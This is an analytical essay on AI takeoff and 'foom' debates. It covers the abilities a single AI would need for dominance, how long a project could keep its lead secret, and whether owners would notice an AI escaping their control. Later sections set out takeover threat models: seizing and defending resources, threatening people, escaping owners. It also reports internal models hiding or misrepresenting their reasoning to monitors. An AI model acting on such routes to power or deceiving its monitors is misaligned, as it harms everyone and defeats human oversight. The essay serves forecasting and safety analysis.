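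If he is right, AI improves at many abilities before the first step is complete, and the world has plenty of warning. Yudkowsky's older writing suggests that programming might instead come first. He argued that people are poor programmers for their general level of intelligence because they evolved no part of the brain for writing code, so an AI might pull far ahead of them there. Christiano replied that actual programming models learn to work in much the same way as people, with similar tools, and have no special faculty for code.

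There is still some reason to expect AI to become capable of AI research earlier than of the work in an average profession. AI companies know the work well, have records of it to train on, can check much of it automatically and benefit from it themselves. But OpenAI's results show that this advantage is limited, since its agents fail at three-quarters of the tasks in one important part of the work.

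Another participant in the exchange thought that an AI could hardly be good at only one science, since the same human brain can do both astrophysics and biochemistry. By this argument, an AI that could do first-rate research in one science would need little more to do the same in the others. Current models' weakness at vision is only mild evidence against this, because astrophysics has more in common with biochemistry than with counting mugs in a photograph. Epoch's tests are more relevant, because the models had trouble choosing ideas and recognising important findings, which every science requires.

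### What dominance would require

An AI that had mastered every science could still depend on people for electricity, chips and a place to operate. Hanson told Open Philanthropy that a single AI could gain a decisive advantage only if it could reach its goals without trading or cooperating with anyone in any domain. Early humans were in a similar position, because other species could neither copy what humans had learned nor trade with them for it. Later innovators usually gained a significant but not decisive advantage, because others could copy their methods or offer something they needed in return.

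His example is the industrial revolution, when Europeans were generally better at innovation than other peoples but needed to trade with regions that were still superior in other respects, so their methods spread. This is doubtful evidence that trade prevents dominance, since several European states came to rule much of Asia and Africa while trading with both. It is better evidence against dominance by a single power, because those states competed with one another and their conquests took generations.

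Hanson's condition also seems too strict. An architect who types faster than her assistant may still employ him, because her time is better spent designing. She benefits from his work without depending on it. A very capable AI could likewise keep trading with people in many fields even if it could manage without them. Trade limits its power only where others can refuse to supply something that it can't replace in time. A new AI project would need many such things, and advanced chips would be among the most important.

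Theft would shorten the list of abilities the AI needs, but it would still need several. Hanson's version includes stopping others from taking the resources back, which takes more than hacking. A bank can freeze stolen money, and a government can cut off a data centre's power. To keep what it took, the AI would have to defend itself physically, or persuade or threaten the people able to stop it. It would need to understand strategy, and probably to control weapons or machines that could replace human workers.

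The AI would also have to be reliable. If each step of a hundred-step plan succeeds 98% of the time, the whole plan succeeds only about 13% of the time, unless the AI notices and corrects its mistakes. Current models' errors with images would seriously handicap an AI that had to operate robots, but would matter much less for one that wrote software. Kelly and colleagues tested models without tools, though, and a system that could enlarge an image or check its own count would presumably do better. The rapid improvement between versions also suggests that such a weakness might not last through a takeoff of even one or two years.

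The range of abilities needed for dominance depends partly on who controls the AI. A small independent project would need its system to supply nearly everything, from computer security to manufacturing. A large government already has soldiers, factories and power stations, so it could gain a great deal from an AI that excelled only at research and planning.

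## Whether one project can keep its gains from others

Even an AI with every ability needed for dominance would give its owner little power over rivals who had one just as good. For one project to win, it has to keep its gains from others long enough to matter. Hanson doubts that it could, because powerful technologies seldom stay secret for long. But a project can keep several kinds of secrets, and its gains can also stay with it without secrecy.

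### What a project might hide

A company that makes a large advance can hide that the advance exists. Rivals then don't know there is anything to copy, and governments see no reason to step in. Or the company can announce the advance but keep secret how it works, as a soft-drink maker sells its cola but guards the recipe. The company might also fail to notice its own AI's new abilities or goals.

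Hanson's argument mainly requires the venture to keep others from learning how its innovation works. In the 2023 blog post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* answers, he wrote that the venture must "prevent other ventures from using its key innovation during this explosive period." Rivals may know the innovation exists as long as they can't use it, though hiding it would help because they wouldn't try to steal something they had never heard of. The owners' ignorance matters only if the AI escapes their control.

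The words "during this explosive period" also affect how long the secret has to last. In Quillette, Hanson required one project to keep the secret for a long time. But the foom he described in 2017 takes hours to months, so keeping it for a few months might be enough. Companies routinely keep a new product to themselves for half a year, so the fact that very few groups have kept a powerful technology to themselves for decades is weaker evidence against foom than it first appears.

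### Why technical secrets leak

Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. A contract can stop them from taking documents, but they still remember which experiments failed. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google for OpenAI, as The Information reported. Within a week John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) counted him among several recent defections. Others leave in protest. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

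Companies also give methods away. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

When a company does withhold a method, rivals can often work it out. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how the model was trained. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar scores and a paper describing its own training method. Rivals knew from OpenAI's release that the approach worked, so they only had to find a way of doing it.

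Hanson made a related criticism of Bostrom in 2014. Bostrom expected the first project to win partly because the second might be far behind, as with nuclear weapons and rockets, which different countries first built years or decades apart. Hanson objected that superintelligence would need far more innovation than a project of that size could produce alone.

Language models have weakened this objection, but the doubt about the lags is still reasonable. A country that learned how to build a bomb still needed years to produce uranium or plutonium, whereas an AI company that learns a better training method can try it immediately on chips it already owns.

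### The atomic bomb and the hidden AI project

People who think a large project can stay secret usually cite the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. It employed more than 100,000 people, yet most of the world first heard of it when the bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

The secrecy worked much better against the public than against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed details of the bomb's design to Soviet intelligence. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, had already noticed in 1942 that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he concluded from their silence that they were working on a weapon.

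The Soviet Union did not test its own bomb until 1949. Its scientists had known much of the American design since 1945, so secrecy explains only part of the delay. They also had to find uranium and build reactors. A shortage of advanced chips could similarly delay rivals of the leader in AI. But four years as the only nuclear power did not let the United States dominate everyone else.

In the early 2020s, a participant in an online discussion of takeoff estimated how far ahead a secret AI project on this scale could get. The estimate assumed that the United States had spent about $1 trillion on one over five years, 10,000 times the roughly $100 million cost of leading public projects. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing roughly tenfold a year, and at that rate the public projects would close the 10,000-fold gap in just under four years. AI Impacts would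 not have counted such a lead as even a ten-year discontinuity.

This estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Public AI projects have since become vastly more expensive, so outspending them 10,000-fold would be much harder. The estimate also assumed that ability follows spending, that secret spending is as effective as open spending, and that the trend would continue. If spending had grown tenfold only every two years, the same project would have been eight years ahead. Another participant pointed out that sudden increases in spending had caused several of the jumps AI Impacts found. A four-year lead would be very long in a takeoff that lasted only two years.

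### Why a short lead may be enough

In an essay written after his catalogue of takeoff definitions, Barnett counted a takeoff as foom only if the winner pulls ahead so quickly that everyone else either fails to notice until it is too late or is unable to prevent it. Either condition is enough. A rival government that read about every step in the newspaper but could not build data centres in time would be as helpless as one that had never heard of the project.

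The value of a lead also depends on the pace of progress:

lead in years of progress at the old rate = lead in calendar time × speed-up

If AI research speeds up tenfold, a project that is six months ahead has a lead equal to five years of progress at the old rate.

| Lead in calendar time | At twice the old pace | At 10 times | At 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 5 months | 2 years |
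| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 25 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Five years of progress at the pace before April 2024 is roughly the gap on the ECI between GPT-4 and the leading models of October 2026. A project could build a lead that large without its capabilities jumping at any point.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued in 2019 that a gradual takeoff can still give one side a decisive strategic advantage. Military history offers some support. A great power's army in 1945 would have easily defeated any army of 1915, even though weapons had improved gradually over those thirty years. If AI compressed thirty years of such progress into three, a one-year lead could equal about ten years of weapons development at the earlier pace.

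That last step is the doubtful one, because a five-year lead in AI software does not necessarily bring a five-year lead in weapons. Engineers still have to test designs, and factories have to build them. Barnett also expects AI to have automated much of the economy before any system is capable of foom, so the leader's opponents would already be running their industries and defences on very good AI. A lead that would overwhelm the world of 2026 might give the leader much less advantage over them.

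### When rivals speed up too

The usual reply is that faster progress won't help the leader if everyone else also gets faster, but that depends on when rivals speed up.

Suppose one project is six months ahead of its rivals when its AI makes its research ten times as fast. If each rival has to build its own research AI before it can speed up, it will still reach every stage six months after the leader, but the gap in ability will grow to five years of progress at the old rate. If every project gets the same research AI on the same day, the leader will stay ahead by six months of progress at the old rate, which its rivals can now make in 18 days.

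The table shows cases between these extremes, in which the leader works at ten times the old pace for a year and a rival works at its own constant pace.

| Rival's pace | Gap after a year, in progress at the old rate | Rival's delay behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 9.5 years | 11 months |
| 5 times | 5.5 years | 6.6 months |
| 9 times | 1.5 years | 8 weeks |
| 10 times | 0.5 years | 18 days |

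The rival needs almost all of the speed-up to keep the gap small. If it moves at half the leader's pace, it progresses five times as fast as before but still falls five years further behind.

A company that sells its best research AI helps its rivals keep up, even if it never explains how it built the system. If it kept the AI for its own staff, rivals would have to wait until they could build one themselves.

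Theft could also close the gap. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They think China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the model itself. The thief would still need enough chips to run it. A leader with ten times as many chips could still run ten times as many copies of the same AI researcher after the theft. But a chip advantage wouldn't guarantee a long lead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wrote that the American lead over China was far shorter than the many years he thinks it would take to make superintelligence safe.

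### Who gets the best models

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. Twenty gave a clear view on whether companies would release an AI that could substantially speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep it internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so these results are a rough guide to opinion in the field.

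In twelve interviews, researchers said a release would help competitors. Ten mentioned that computing power is limited and that chips serving customers can't also run experiments. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. Some worried about distillation, in which a rival trains a model on a better model's answers. A company could avoid this by keeping its largest model private and selling only smaller models trained on it.

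AI companies also have a financial reason not to keep their gains secret. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that people overrate the chance of secrecy, because AI companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. Others expected leaks, boasting by the companies, or government intervention. One thought the FBI would raid any company that tried to keep such a system to itself.

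The release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 fell between the two predictions. Anthropic announced the model and published its results, but gave access only to selected users. Even within the American government, the National Security Agency was reportedly using the model while CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks, had no access, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

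Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, that by November both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

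If a project keeps the best research AI to itself, its rivals have to work without it, whether the project fears misuse or wants to get ahead.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so rivals have access to at least the capabilities of the best one. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best public models, and further behind unreleased models by an amount that outsiders couldn't measure.

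### Known results and hidden methods

The companies were open about AI speeding up their research. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) described two disclosures from leading laboratories in a single week of September, both of which said that AI was doing more and more of the work on the next generation of AI. The existence of stronger models was also public. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

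The companies guarded their methods much more closely. When Perrigo (2026) wrote about self-improving AI for TIME in October, in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, outsiders still rarely saw how the companies pursued it. In the METR assessment of November, Anthropic withheld most of the evidence but not the conclusion. METR said that some of the removals were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

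This is close to the secrecy Hanson's argument needs, since rivals know that something works but not how. OpenAI's first reasoning model was in the same situation, and its method stayed secret for about four months. Methods for running thousands of AI researchers may be harder to reconstruct, because a rival can't buy the finished product and study it.

Secrecy about methods also left outsiders unsure about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that there was one jump at Mythos Preview and the trend was otherwise unchanged. That conclusion no longer held once the internal models were considered, and including the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

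Even specialists were surprised by how much AI was speeding up progress. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding it up by a factor of about 1.7 in November. In the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts, made less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by then was under 4%. Specialists could be surprised without a sudden technical advance because most of the relevant data stayed inside the companies.

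### What the law and the companies' own rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires companies to reveal how they train their models, so both do more to keep outsiders from being surprised than to help rivals catch up.

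Many safety rules apply only when a company releases a model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that these rules miss automated AI research because it happens before release. Anthropic says that by August, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of its research and development work. California's law partly fills this gap, because it also covers catastrophic risks from models used only internally. But companies send summaries of their assessments of these risks to a state office, and the public doesn't see them.

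Anthropic's chief executive proposed stricter rules at the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One would initially make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop a more capable one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

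In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, published in December, Patel (2026) suggested an amendment that would let a company use a model to build its successor only after the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Otherwise, he expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, partly because faster progress makes any delay matter more and partly because the delay itself should lengthen. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't advance AI research, such as building safeguards, dealing with lawyers and teaching the model to design slides, and a company close to superintelligence would have little reason to do it.

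Patel answers the objection that the best models are too dangerous to release by arguing that a model too untrustworthy for the public is far too untrustworthy to build its successor. This argument is persuasive for models that might deceive their makers, but less so for misuse. A company could trust its own staff not to build a biological weapon and still have good reason to worry about a few among millions of customers. Patel replies that monitoring too weak to catch such a customer would also miss AI agents sabotaging the next model.

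His amendment would make it hard for a company to get several generations ahead of the public without anyone noticing. It would do less to help rivals keep up. Patel thinks it might be sensible for the public versions to refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use them to build successors. American rivals would then lose that help too, although the wait would still slow the leader. If only American companies had to wait, a Chinese project could use the time to catch up.

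### Would the owners notice?

In Hanson's scenario, the AI also has to outgrow its owners' control without their noticing. In reply to *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he pointed out that the AI's later superintelligence can't explain how it does this.

One commenter answered that ordinary carelessness could explain it. In 2023 nobody had a good way to measure the qualities that would make a model dangerous, and companies had no automatic switch to stop training if a model became too capable. Most of their staff did not expect a sudden leap, so the companies might never build such a switch. Even if a switch stopped training, managers might test the model, find nothing obviously wrong and resume training. If they paused to work on safety instead, an impatient employee could take the design to a less careful company.

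Hanson replied that businesses watch their revenue closely and would soon investigate if customers began to leave. The commenter doubted this, because most software is full of bugs that its makers miss or ignore. More importantly, an AI that intended to seize power would have no reason to upset customers beforehand.

Companies now measure much more than they did in 2023. Sarma and colleagues consider them the best placed to track how far AI is automating AI research, though competition and fear of regulation may make them reluctant to share the results. Anthropic's record suggests that a company would notice its research becoming twice as fast but might be slow to recognise the full extent of the speedup. In May 2026 METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating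 it. In November METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A delay of three or four months does little harm at today's pace, but at ten times the old pace, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years used to.

Goals are harder to observe than abilities. According to the sources Mills interviewed, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to the people monitoring them. These models aren't superintelligent, so much more modest abilities might explain the owners' early ignorance, though Hanson is right that superintelligence can't. Unreleased models were also behind some of the most serious AI security incidents of 2026. The companies found out about those incidents, but there is no way to tell from the known cases how many others went unnoticed.

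An AI could also escape from owners who foresaw the danger. Employees at both companies told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety, while Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. A company that believes its rival is a month behind may understand the risk and still continue.
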